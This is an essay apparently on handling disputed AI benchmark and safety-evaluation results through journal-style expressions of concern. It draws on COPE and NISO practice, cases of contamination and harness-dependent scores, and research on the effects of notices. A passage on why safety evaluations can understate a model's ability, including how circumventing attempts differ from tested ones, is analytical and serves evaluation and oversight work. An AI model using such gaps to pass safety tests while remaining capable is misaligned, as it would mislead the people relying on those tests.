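# Expressions of concern for disputed AI evaluation results

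## What it means for an AI result to be disputed

An AI evaluation result is a published finding about what a model can do or how safely it behaves, usually based on a test score. It becomes disputed when someone gives a credible reason to doubt it and nobody has yet settled whether the doubt is right. When a scientific paper is disputed, the journal can publish an expression of concern, which is a notice that the paper may be unreliable. Journals do this while the question is open or when nobody can settle it. People who publish AI results have no agreed equivalent.

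In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open language model. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026) reported that it beat a model of identical design by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Outsiders then found reworded GPQA test questions in the consortium's published training data. The article, online since 13 July, did not mention the problem until an update on 24 July.

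### Who publishes AI results

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. The tasks can be exam questions, programming jobs or puzzle games. University groups, nonprofits and companies build benchmarks, and a benchmark's maintainer is whoever owns its tasks, answer keys and scoring code. Developers now often rely on benchmark scores to decide where to put money and research effort, according to Stanford University (2025). Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep learning boom to 2012, when a neural network far outscored its rivals on an image-classification benchmark called ImageNet.

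The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and scores its responses. It influences results more than one might expect, because it also sets which tools the model can use and what the model remembers from one request to the next, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. Maintainers usually publish an official harness, but developers and outside testers often run their own.

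A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Some maintainers run a leaderboard for their own test, as the ARC Prize foundation does for its ARC-AGI puzzle games. Others are independent businesses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests behind the company's Intelligence Index, a ranking the press follows closely.

Developers write both model cards and system cards. A model card describes a model, its intended uses and its evaluation results. A system card is longer, comes out with a major model, and also reports safety tests and the developer's conclusions from them. These documents vary in detail. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who complained that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra left out even the number of items in the company's hallucination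 test. Outside evaluators also publish results, sometimes subject to the developer's approval. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Nearly all AI scores therefore have no result from another party that could contradict them, so the number of disputes is probably a poor guide to how many scores are wrong.

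### Five kinds of dispute

A critic who calls a score wrong may be making any of five claims, which require quite different evidence to settle.

The publisher may have misreported the number. The published figure may differ from the one the test produced, or it may be for a version of the model that customers cannot get. Forlini established from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again within about a day. OpenAI described its edits as fixes. Disputes of this sort should be short because the developer can look up the number in its records of the run, though outsiders mostly can't.

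The test's own answer key may be wrong. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint reporting 63 wrong answer keys among 69 disputed questions in MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They had tested twelve models on 5,406 questions, so the known errors affect about 1.2% of the questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score roughly 98.8%, and a model that repeated the key's errors would beat it. This effect matters when the leading models all score in the nineties and the gaps between them are a point or less, but it is too small to matter when one model scores 60% and another 80%. Stanford University describes the same distortion more generally, saying that flawed questions promote weaker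 models and penalise better ones.

A model may also have trained on the test. This is called contamination, and it means that the training data included test questions or close copies of them, as happened with Soofi S. A contaminated score partly measures memory, but this may not be visible from the score alone. The Decoder reports that Soofi S's GPQA results rose from 32.3 to 43.4 points during training, which looked just like its progress on other tests. Unlike a misreported score, a contaminated one can't be corrected without training the model again or writing a new test, even when everyone agrees that contamination happened, because nobody can tell how many of the points came from the leaked questions.

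In another group of disputes, two parties ran the same test on the same model under different conditions, and both reported their results accurately. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Differences can also come from elicitation more broadly, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's ability, or from a scoring choice that few readers would think to ask about. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA Diamond when testers counted refusals to answer as failures, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

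Disagreement like this seems to be common wherever it can be noticed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those gaps will be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, and the 181 cases are a small part of the corpus. Still, a reader who assumes that a benchmark score depends only on the model will often be wrong. The practical harm comes when someone compares scores obtained under different conditions. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9% with the previous model's 7.8%, which came from the other, more restrictive harness.

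Finally, a score may be right but not support the conclusion somebody draws from it, so people can dispute the conclusion without contesting the score. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives a simple example of people claiming that a model has a doctor's expertise because it does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

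### Why the conclusion matters most for safety

Safety claims are especially open to this last objection. A capability claim is that a model can do something, and a high score is fairly direct evidence for it if the model had not seen the questions. A safety claim is that a model cannot or will not do something harmful, or that its safeguards work. The evidence for it is usually a low score or an absence of failures, which could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not draw it out.

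An accurate score can still lead to a false conclusion. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public puzzles with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI's staff let the model keep its reasoning and summarised the older material instead of deleting it. Underestimating a model's ability at a puzzle game does little harm. But if the tasks had been steps in making a weapon, and a system card had cited the 13.3% as evidence that the model was not much use for that purpose, the reassurance would have been false even though the score was accurate.

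Suppose testers try 300 times to get dangerous instructions out of a model and fail every time. A model that produced them on 1% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the result cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 1% with 95% confidence. At that rate, close to 10,000 of a million attempts would succeed. The calculation also assumes that real attempts resemble the tested ones, and people trying to get around a safeguard will look for attempts that do not.

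Vague terms make disputes harder to settle. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a review of 445 benchmarks, about half of which set out to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without clearly defining them. If a developer reports 98% on a harmlessness test, a critic can accept the score but deny that the model is harmless. They are then disagreeing about what "harmless" means, and running the test again won't settle that. Reuel and colleagues found that independent reporting is more common for safety benchmarks than for most others. This helps to catch wrong scores, but it doesn't establish that a model with a high score is safe.

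### One result or the whole benchmark

Some of these complaints concern a single result, and others concern every score on a benchmark. If OpenAI publishes the wrong hallucination rate, one figure is in doubt and OpenAI is responsible for it. The maintainer is responsible if MMLU has wrong answer keys, but the error casts doubt on the scores of every model tested on those questions, including models whose developers did nothing wrong and may not know about the complaint.

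The two also differ in scale. Reuel and colleagues' collection has 635 benchmarks, with an average of about 160 results each. A warning on a benchmark's page would have to reach all of that benchmark's results, as well as the copies in launch posts, model cards and news stories. Wrong answer keys lower scores most for models that know the right answers, so the maintainer cannot correct the results by adding the same number of points to every score.

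Contamination can be of either sort. In the Soofi case, the fault was in one consortium's training data, and the obvious remedy applied only to that consortium. But the cause was a quirk of GPQA. It has no separate training set, and on Hugging Face, where developers download it, the whole test has the default label "train". According to The Decoder, Soofi's software selected material by label and so included the test along with the practice questions. Any other developer who selected data in the same way could have made the same mistake, and few of them publish enough of their data for outsiders to check. A complaint about one model can therefore become a reasonable question about a benchmark, and whoever writes a notice has to decide how widely it should apply.

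### From silence to retraction

A publisher that receives a credible complaint can leave the score up unchanged. It can also change the score without telling anyone, which is arguably worse because people who copied the earlier score have no way to learn that it changed. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what has changed about an assessment whenever they revise a score.

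A correction is a published change to part of a work whose main findings still stand. A retraction, the most serious step, is a published statement that readers cannot rely on a work's findings. The work normally remains available, marked as retracted.

Supersession falls between them. It replaces a result with a newer one while the old one stays on record. AI publishers do this constantly. Artificial Analysis lists fourteen tests as "legacy", including GPQA Diamond, and readers can't tell from the label whether a test was moved there because models had mastered it or because it was faulty. A single update can also reorder the rankings. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the company's index in fourth place in October 2026 and lost that position the following week when the index changed. Supersession is convenient for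 everyone because it requires no judgement on the old score, but it therefore leaves any dispute about that score unresolved.

A publisher has to decide a dispute before it can correct or retract a result. Until then, readers see an ordinary score with nothing beside it, as readers of the Soofi article did. At least one project has proposed a step in between. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, describes what its maintainers would do when a developer contests a score. They would keep the record, attach a "disputed" flag with a link to the discussion, invite the developer to submit a new run, and decline to rule on which run is correct. Reuel and colleagues' format has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or superseded, but they found it filled in for none of the 635 benchmarks.

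It is not obvious that disputed AI results need a provisional notice, something between silence and a verdict. OpenAI's 2% hallucination rate was gone in about a day, so a notice that took a week to agree on would have come too late. A dispute over what counts as "harmless" could go on for years, and a warning that is never removed may lose much of its meaning. The case for a notice is strongest when a complaint is credible, takes weeks or months to check, and concerns a score that people are relying on in the meantime.

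## How a journal issues, labels and closes an expression of concern

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) introduced the term "expression of concern", and the US National Library of Medicine has indexed journal notices of this kind since 2004, according to *Correcting the Literature*, part of a white paper from the Council of Science Editors (CSE).

Many publishers take their rules from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) calls COPE's guidelines the de facto standard for retraction, and COPE's member publishers commit to following them. The same study lists four ways to correct the published record (withdrawal, correction, retraction and removal). It leaves out the expression of concern, which makes some sense because an expression of concern doesn't correct anything.

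COPE did not publish a separate guideline on expressions of concern until 2025, when it also revised its *Retraction Guidelines*. The 2019 version of the *Retraction Guidelines* referred editors to the web page of a 2018 forum discussion for advice on these notices.

### When an editor should publish one

Under COPE's 2025 guideline, the central test for an expression of concern is whether the concerns are "substantial and credible enough to warrant alerting readers" and the editor has too little information to decide whether to correct or retract (quoted in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*). COPE also recommends a notice when investigating or resolving a credible concern will take some time, such as several months.

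This covers much more than suspected fraud. Kristin Inman, who manages publication ethics at the American Physiological Society, summarised the criteria in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*:

- The concerns are significant and credible, but the evidence of misconduct is inconclusive.
- There is evidence of misconduct, and the authors' institution is still investigating or has declined to.
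- The editor has asked the authors for more information and they can't supply it immediately.
- The article breaches a journal or publisher policy and nobody can put this right, for example because the data existed at publication but are no longer available.

Inman reserves corrections for small errors that involve no misconduct. Retraction generally needs clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that somebody committed misconduct such as plagiarism. An expression of concern may involve a suspected fault that is just as bad, so it differs from a retraction mainly in how much the editor knows.

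*Expressing Concern and Other Corrections in the Scientific Literature*, an older article in Science Editor, recommended an expression of concern for intermediate cases, where a retraction may be unwarranted but a typical correction may not go far enough. This makes the notice a measure of medium severity. If an editor is certain that a paper contains a moderately serious error, an expression of concern might be appropriate on the older view but would be a mistake under the 2025 test, because the editor already knows enough to choose between correcting and retracting.

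COPE is less clear about whether the editor has to act. Its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) advises editors who are uncertain about a paper that they "could consider" a notice, but later advises that they should publish one if the decision on retraction is delayed. Under ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, the editor starts an inquiry, considers informing the institution and the funders, and may publish a notice while the inquiry runs.

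One reason editors wait is that they depend on universities to investigate. In a case that one editor brought to COPE, a university had confirmed that it was investigating but could not predict how long this would take. It agreed to keep the journal informed, but more than three and a half months later it had sent nothing, despite prompting. The editor asked whether the journal could ethically publish an expression of concern in the meantime. Under the 2025 criteria it could, if the complaint was credible, because an investigation was pending and had already gone on for months.

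The revised retraction guidelines also list things that should not delay a retraction, including uncooperative authors and waiting for the outcome of an institutional investigation. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose work has led to many retractions, welcomed this but told Retraction Watch that the advice on timing was still too vague. Grey thought a journal should publish a retraction within a few weeks of deciding on it. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said COPE had set no time limit because cases vary so widely in length, and pointed to the new guideline on expressions of concern as a way to alert readers earlier.

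Some disputes don't call for a notice. ICMJE suggests that when nobody has proved misconduct, a journal could publish an exchange of letters to the editor to highlight matters of debate. This option seems to best fit disputes about what an AI evaluation score means. Both sides may already have all the evidence they need, so the journal would mislead readers if it published a notice promising further investigation.

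### Who decides

The journal's editor decides whether to issue an expression of concern. COPE's advice on retractions says publishers can support an investigation, recommend a course of action and issue the notice jointly with the editor, but the editor should make the final decision unless compromised or facing a conflict of interest. This is meant to limit the influence of business interests. Expressions of concern seem to follow the same pattern, and some carry the names of both editor and publisher.

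COPE has long advised that editors do not need authors' consent to issue an expression of concern, and ICMJE accepts a notice with the editor as its sole author. For retractions, ICMJE prefers that the paper's authors sign the notice, but it allows for authors who are unwilling or unable.

Authors can still obstruct an inquiry. In another case submitted to COPE, an author responded to a request for documents by threatening legal action against the editor-in-chief, and sent nothing. When the journal asked again a year later, the author said the original data were lost or inaccessible because they existed only in patients' paper files and on an old computer. Record-keeping standards required authors to keep such data for 15 years. The journal then published an expression of concern on two of the author's articles, saying that there were concerns about the data's validity and that it had asked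 the author for the data. Both statements would have been true even if the data were valid, which presumably left the author little to sue over. Under the 2025 criteria, the journal could have published much the same text a year earlier.

When authors do have data, PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, may seek to publish their material with the notice. Authors can refuse, but PLOS's *Editorial Notes, Corrections, Expressions of Concern, and Retractions* warns that refusing may affect the decision to resolve the case with an expression of concern. This gives PLOS some leverage, because the alternative is probably retraction, although the policy doesn't say so. PLOS may also inform the authors' institution, a data repository or another journal that has a related article.

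This process assumes that the person judging the work did not write it. An AI developer that publishes a system card is both its author and publisher, and the card has no editor.

### What readers see

A notice can be so general that readers can't tell which results may be wrong. For example, the editors of *JACC: Advances* reported in an *Expression of Concern* (2026) that there were concerns about the integrity of data "and/or analyses" in a paper from the KETO-CTA trial, and that a confidential review was under way.

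The *PLOS One* editors' *Expression of Concern* (2025), on a paper about surgical training during the pandemic, is also short but more informative. The editors had doubts about the peer review of a series of submissions that included the paper. They advised caution and added that they had no evidence that any author was involved. This addition matters because readers tend to read doubt about a paper as an accusation against the people who wrote it.

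In June 2024 the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), which develops standards for publishers and libraries, approved a recommended practice that covers labelling, *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)*. Publishers don't have to follow it. It covers how a notice reaches readers and software. NISO left decisions about when to issue one to bodies such as COPE.

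NISO treats an expression of concern as a separate publication. The notice has its own web address and, if the publisher uses DOIs (permanent identifiers for articles), its own DOI. Its title should identify the article, for example as "Expression of concern for:" followed by the article's title. The notice should be free to read. The article and the notice link to each other. ICMJE also wants the notice in the journal's table of contents, so that indexes include it.

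Software needs the links in a form it can process. Many publishers store article records in an XML format called JATS, and NISO's recommended tags come in pairs, one for each record:

| | Tag in the article's record | Tag in the notice's record |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of concern | `related-article-type="expression-of-concern"`, with the notice's DOI | `related-article-type="object-of-concern"`, with the article's DOI |
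| Retraction | `related-article-type="retraction-forward"`, with the notice's DOI | `related-article-type="retracted-article"`, with the article's DOI |

With both tags, a program can find either record from the other. NISO also recommends that publishers register the link with Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs. The notice then appears in Crossmark, Crossref's service for telling readers about updates to an article, and other databases can retrieve it. PLOS gives a DOI and a Crossmark entry to all four of its notice types: corrections, expressions of concern, retractions and editorial notes.

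Publishers mark retracted articles much more heavily. They put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, watermark the PDF and add a running header with the date. An article under an expression of concern normally keeps its title and gets no watermark. This seems fair to authors whom nobody has yet shown to be wrong, but it means that a copied citation includes no warning, whereas the citation of a retracted paper includes the word "RETRACTED". The problem would be worse for AI scores, because people usually copy them as bare numbers.

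NISO considers it essential to link the notice and the article but only recommends giving the reason for the notice, since the law may restrict what a publisher can share. For example, a journal may need a university's consent to publish the university's finding of misconduct, and without that consent the publisher can't add the relevant tag. NISO warns that people and machines may treat a missing tag as a sign that there are no such concerns, when there may be some.

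The same warning applies when a paper has no expression of concern. The paper may be sound, or nobody may have checked it. If AI results had such labels, an unlabelled score would usually mean that nobody had checked it, since Reuel and colleagues found few scores that a second party had also reported.

NISO generally requires one notice per article, but it accepts a single notice when the same event, such as one investigation, affects several. If a retraction notice covers more than three articles, its title gives their number and the reason instead of their titles, and every affected article still needs its own link to the notice. A notice about a faulty benchmark would likewise need a link from each score. When an author has committed fraud, ICMJE says editors may ask the author's institution to vouch for the author's earlier work and, failing that, may publish an announcement that its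 validity is uncertain.

### How a notice ends

NISO describes four ways an expression of concern can end. The journal may publish a retraction or a correction. The expression of concern may turn out to be erroneous, incomplete or no longer relevant. Or the editors may be unable to resolve concerns that are not serious enough for retraction, in which case the notice stays permanently.

COPE's guideline has three outcomes: the article needs no change, it needs a correction or retraction, or the concerns remain unresolved. COPE still allows a permanent notice. The main difference from NISO's scheme is that COPE explicitly covers an article that turns out to be sound. Such an article has to fall under NISO's third ending, as one whose notice is no longer relevant.

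Notices often seem to be permanent because the original data have been lost. The *Expression of Concern* (2025) in *Channels* is about a 2014 paper on Alzheimer's disease in mice. After a third party complained in 2025, the journal and publisher confirmed unexpected similarities between images that were supposed to show different samples. The authors responded but could no longer provide the original data. The editors decided that the overall findings were unaffected, advised caution about one panel of one figure, and closed the matter unless they received further information. The *Expression of Concern* (2026) in the *Journal of Enzyme Inhibition and Medicinal Chemistry* describes a nearly identical case, involving a 2019 paper with duplicated protein bands, in which the editors noted that another figure supported the finding.

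These two notices are hardly provisional. The editors had investigated, found a specific fault and knew they could get no further. Some contaminated AI scores, such as those of Soofi S, would probably end up in the same position.

According to NISO, some publishers use expressions of concern only as interim notices, while others also use them as final decisions. A reader who sees only the label therefore cannot tell whether an investigation is in progress or has stopped. NISO asks publishers to say in the notice when the editors don't intend to follow up. This is sensible, but software that reads only the tags will miss the most important fact about the notice, because it appears only in the text.

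NISO wants the notice to remain part of the record however the case ends. Any changes to it should be made openly and dated. If a retraction follows, the article's page should link to both notices, ideally in chronological order, so that readers can see what the journal knew and when. The notice and its links should also stay in place if the journal moves to another publisher. If a publisher closes without arranging for anyone to take over its journals, there may be no way to issue a notice, and abandoned benchmarks would have the same problem.

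NISO's examples of dated events in an article's history include an expression of concern and a retraction, but not the closing of a notice in the article's favour. A cleared article could therefore keep its "expression-of-concern" link indefinitely, and a program that didn't read the text couldn't detect that the editors were satisfied.

### What editors have objected to

Editors discussed several of these problems, including stigma, at the COPE forum in February 2018. In a comment on the forum's web page, COPE's *Expressions of Concern*, a contributor called the name a poor choice because "concern" implies that something is wrong, when often there is only an unanswered question. The contributor thought this made editors wait a long time, since they were not certain of the concern and were expecting more information. The contributor proposed a neutral "editor's note", which the journal could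 publish early and resolve with a second note stating the outcome.

The 2025 guideline keeps the name "expression of concern", so the stigma remains. Under the guideline, an editor need not wait to be sure that something is wrong, because a credible concern that will take months to resolve is enough. The name will still put some editors off, so it is unclear whether they will publish sooner. A milder notice might help, but editors could also use it to avoid issuing an expression of concern when a complaint is serious.

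Another objection was that an expression of concern can become a "retraction light", which a journal could use to discredit a paper when it lacks the evidence to retract it or wants to avoid a dispute. COPE has partly addressed this. The 2025 test depends on missing information, and COPE (2025), in its October newsletter, described the two guidelines as having "distinct but complementary roles" and mentioned advice on when an expression of concern is not appropriate. But a notice can still be permanent, and if a paper's authors can't produce their old data, most readers will see it as a mild verdict against them. COPE probably can't avoid this without telling editors to withhold what they know.

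Forum participants also raised the risk of defamation claims, which makes journals word their notices vaguely. Vague wording protects the journal but does some harm to the authors. Readers of the *Channels* notice have reason to doubt one panel of one figure, while readers of the *JACC: Advances* notice may reasonably doubt the whole paper. The 2025 guideline gives more detail about what a notice should contain, which should help where editors are vague out of habit, but it can't change defamation law. The *JACC: Advances* notice was still vague, though it appeared after the guideline and its editors cited COPE's guidelines as a basis for their review. This is only one notice, but an editor with a confidential inquiry under way probably has good reasons to write as little as possible.

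The most promising idea at the forum was to give an article a changeable status beside a permanent note. The status would be a short marker, such as "under review" or "cleared", that editors would update as the case progressed. The note would be a dated explanation of what the editors knew when they wrote it. The journal could then remove an article's warning without hiding that it had issued one.

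Journals already partly separate an article's status from the permanent note about it. The NISO notice is a permanent note, and "RETRACTED:" in a title works as a status. Editors can clear an article when they reach COPE's "no change needed" outcome, but the term "expression of concern" still has to serve as both the marker and the text. Leaderboards could separate the two more easily, since each score is already a database entry that the maintainer can edit. The "disputed" flag proposed for the Every Eval Ever repository is close to this design because it links to a discussion. The maintainers could remove the flag once the parties had settled the dispute and leave the discussion in place.

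## What expressions of concern have done in practice

Editors have issued few expressions of concern, usually long after publication, and have left many of them unresolved. Vaught, Jordan and Bastian (2017), in *Concern noted*, searched PubMed, a database of more than 26 million biomedical records, along with journal websites and other sources. They found 230 notices issued between 1985 and August 2016, affecting 300 publications. About half dated from 2014 or later. The median gap between publication and notice was 900 days, and about a third of the papers had a gap of more than five years. The gap doesn't measure how quickly editors responded, because it includes the time before anyone complained.

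The team looked more closely at the notices from the last two years of that period. Editors cited doubts about data, methods or interpretation for 68% of the affected papers, misconduct for only 11%, and disputes over authorship or ownership of data for 8%. They gave no reason for 5%. Some of the stated reasons were understatements, since in nine cases editors first mentioned only unspecified doubts about validity and later reported misconduct.

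By December 2016, journals had retracted 29 of these papers, corrected 5 and closed 3 more cases with a follow-up notice. For another 28 papers, the expression of concern seemed to be the final decision, and 30 cases were still open.

Many readers would have had trouble finding the notices. Some journals printed them among letters or corrections, put them behind a paywall, or gave them a title that didn't identify the article. Nine notices had disappeared from the journals' websites, and Vaught and colleagues knew of them only from other evidence, such as copies on the Retraction Watch blog. This was before the NISO labelling practice of 2024, so notices may be easier to find now.

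Other studies found similar rates of retraction after a notice. Journals had retracted 25% of the 300 publications in Vaught and colleagues' study by the time it ended. Grieneisen and Zhang's *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (2012) reports 19 retractions among 58 articles. Bočina, Mijatović and Marušić (2026), in *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest*, found 22 among 97 and had no information on what became of the other 75. Their source, the Retraction Watch database, includes some notices because of a link to a retracted paper, so even this rate may be too high.

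Of the retractions that Vaught and colleagues could date, 92% came within two years of the expression of concern. The share is that high partly because many of the notices were less than two years old when the study ended. Still, a notice that has stood for several years without an outcome will probably stay in place.

### How long complaints take

Between March 2013 and February 2020, Andrew Grey, Alison Avenell, Mark Bolland and colleagues reported 463 publications by two research groups to 142 journals. Because they had made the complaints themselves, they could measure the editors' delay. By December 2021, the journals had issued expressions of concern for 95 of the publications and retracted another 83 without issuing one. The other 285 had received neither.

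The median wait was 10.4 months for a notice and 13.1 months for a retraction without a notice. An early warning should come well before a verdict, but the median notice came less than three months sooner than the median retraction, though the two groups contained different papers. Editors later retracted 29 of the 95 papers with notices, after a further median of 5.4 months. They lifted none of the notices, and the other 66 were still in place after a median of 18.1 months.

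Shivantha, Au and colleagues complained about 891 papers between November 2017 and April 2024, and *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025) reports the outcomes. Journals had decided 263 cases by the end of that period: 152 retractions, 75 expressions of concern, 6 corrections and 30 findings that no action was needed. The researchers counted an expression of concern as a decision, although some of the 75 may have been interim notices.

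Shivantha and colleagues put the median time to an outcome at 38 months. This is a Kaplan–Meier estimate, so it also uses the undecided complaints, as evidence that the wait was at least as long as they had already lasted. The medians from Grey's team cover only papers that got a notice or a retraction. They leave out the slowest cases, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that women's health journals are almost four times as slow. The 38-month figure is also uncertain because Shivantha and colleagues sent 621 of their 891 complaints in 2022 or later, and none of those could have been 38 months old by April 2024. The later part of the estimate depends on at most 270 earlier complaints. The finding that only 13% of cases had an outcome within a year is more reliable.

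Both teams picked papers that looked bad, often by going through the other work of authors they already suspected. In the women's health sample, 674 of the 891 papers came from Egypt. Samples like these are good evidence of how journals treat detailed complaints from persistent experts, but they can't show how common unreliable papers are. They also can't show how often journals put notices on sound papers, which is what an author or an AI developer would most want to know. Editors lifted none of 95 notices, but that may only mean that most of the papers deserved them. Vaught and colleagues, who did not select papers in this way, found that journals had formally withdrawn 6 of 221 original notices.

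Journals can be much quicker. According to BMJ Group's *Expression of concern placed on research paper* (2025), *The BMJ* put a notice on a trial of stem cell treatment after heart attacks on 12 November 2025 and promised a decision. BMJ Group's *The BMJ retracts stem cell trial* (2026) announced the retraction less than five months later. The trial's data were in an open repository, and the journal's content integrity editor, Helen Macdonald, said this had allowed readers to identify the problems.

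Even ten months would be slow for AI, where a model can lose its place in a ranking within a week, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. By the time a notice appeared, newer models would usually have replaced the one whose score was in dispute, though a benchmark or a safety claim can stay in use for longer.

### Whether readers respond

Studd, Avenell, Grey and Bolland found little evidence that expressions of concern, retractions or other notices meaningfully affected how often papers were cited. Their 2026 preprint, described in Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*, covered 172 clinical-trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, issued expressions of concern on 38, put some other notice on 41 and done nothing about 70. Citations to papers with and without notices followed much the same course, peaking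 45 to 65 months after publication and then declining.

This may have more to do with the notices' lateness than with notices as such. They came an average of five years after publication, around the time citations peak, and by then the trials had probably spread through reviews and databases. The comparison could also hide an effect, because all 172 papers were under suspicion and researchers who had heard about the case might have avoided every one of them. Jodi Schneider, who studies information quality at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was not convinced that the result generalises. The preprint's authors think it does, because the papers appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers.

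The evidence on retractions is more plentiful but mixed. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) compared retracted papers with others from the same journal and date, and found that the retracted ones were cited significantly less afterwards. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, the median fell from 4 citations before retraction to 1 after, though the articles' age could explain some of that fall. Articles with the word "retraction" in the title were cited no less than those without it. This is discouraging for expressions of concern, which are usually much less visible than a changed title.

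How well known a paper is seems to affect its citations after retraction, but the findings are hard to reconcile. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that, among papers that had already been cited, the more citations a paper had before retraction, the fewer it received afterwards relative to a matched paper. But *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that citations to papers with heavy news coverage rose after retraction, perhaps because researchers were citing them to criticise them. None of these studies measures trust directly, because citation counts include both citations that rely on a paper and citations that warn others about it.

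A prompt notice can also fail to stop people from misreading a paper. In May 2024, *BMJ Public Health* published a paper on excess deaths during the pandemic, and some newspapers took it as evidence that COVID-19 vaccines had killed people. About a month later, the journal added an expression of concern stating that the study established no such link. The journal didn't retract the paper until August 2026, and before then a witness at a US Senate hearing had used it to make the same connection, according to Retraction Watch's *BMJ Group retracts paper on COVID-19 vaccines and mortality* (2026). The notice may have deterred others from doing so, but nobody knows how many.

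Notices could also do harm if readers take the absence of one as reassurance. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed news headlines to about 5,300 online participants. Some saw warnings on a portion of the false headlines, and others saw no warnings. The warnings made the marked headlines somewhat less believable, but they also made the unmarked false headlines seem more accurate than they did to the group that saw no warnings, presumably because participants assumed that someone had checked them. In a second experiment, with about 1,600 people deciding what they would share, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

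How much comfort a reader ought to take from a missing warning depends on how many bad items get one. Suppose a share *p* of papers is unreliable, and journals flag a share *c* of those and no sound ones. The chance that an unflagged paper is unreliable is then *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). With *p* at 10% and *c* at 80%, it is 2.2%, and the missing notice is real evidence. With *c* at 2%, it is 9.8%, and the missing notice means almost nothing. The second case seems closer to the truth. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* found 712 such articles, of which journals had retracted 11 and put expressions of concern on 3. (The researchers had left out articles whose sequences somebody had already corrected, so the true coverage is a little better.)

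Pennycook's participants were members of the public judging political headlines with little other information. The effect should be weaker on specialists, who can read the methods section and mostly know that journals check few papers after publication. It is probably stronger when they rely on work outside their specialism. Most people choosing an AI model from a leaderboard are in that position, so a maintainer who flags disputed scores would do well to mark the unchecked ones too.

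### Nature's note on Google's chip-design paper

One notice concerned the kind of AI result that people now dispute. In June 2021 *Nature* published a paper by Google researchers on a program that arranges the large components of a computer chip. The program used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. The researchers reported that it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in under six hours. They had tested it mainly on Google's own AI chip designs, which the company has not released.

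In February 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego posted a re-test in which human experts typically beat the program. One of its members, Andrew Kahng, had reviewed the Google paper for *Nature* and written an accompanying favourable commentary. *Nature* was already looking into the paper by late March, The Register reported in *Google's claims of super-human AI chip layout back under the microscope* (2023). But the journal did not tell readers of the paper until 20 September, when it added an editor's note that "the performance claims in this article have been called into question". The editors wrote that they were investigating and would act if appropriate. The next day *Nature* withdrew the commentary because Kahng's view of the work had changed.

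The note served the same purpose as an expression of concern, though *Nature* did not call it one. It identified the claims in doubt without giving the reasons, and a spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal could not discuss specifics (*Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023). Withholding the reasons did little to protect anyone, since the critics' reasons were already public.

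Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) makes the critics' case most fully. Markov, a specialist in chip-design software, objects that Google's paper gave results for only five blocks of the company's chips and that the code, released seven months later, lacked parts needed to reproduce them. Two other groups, one of them inside Google, found that simulated annealing did better. This method from the 1980s makes many small changes to a layout, sometimes accepting a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Markov also argues that Google's program benefited from starting positions supplied by commercial software, which Google's paper did not disclose.

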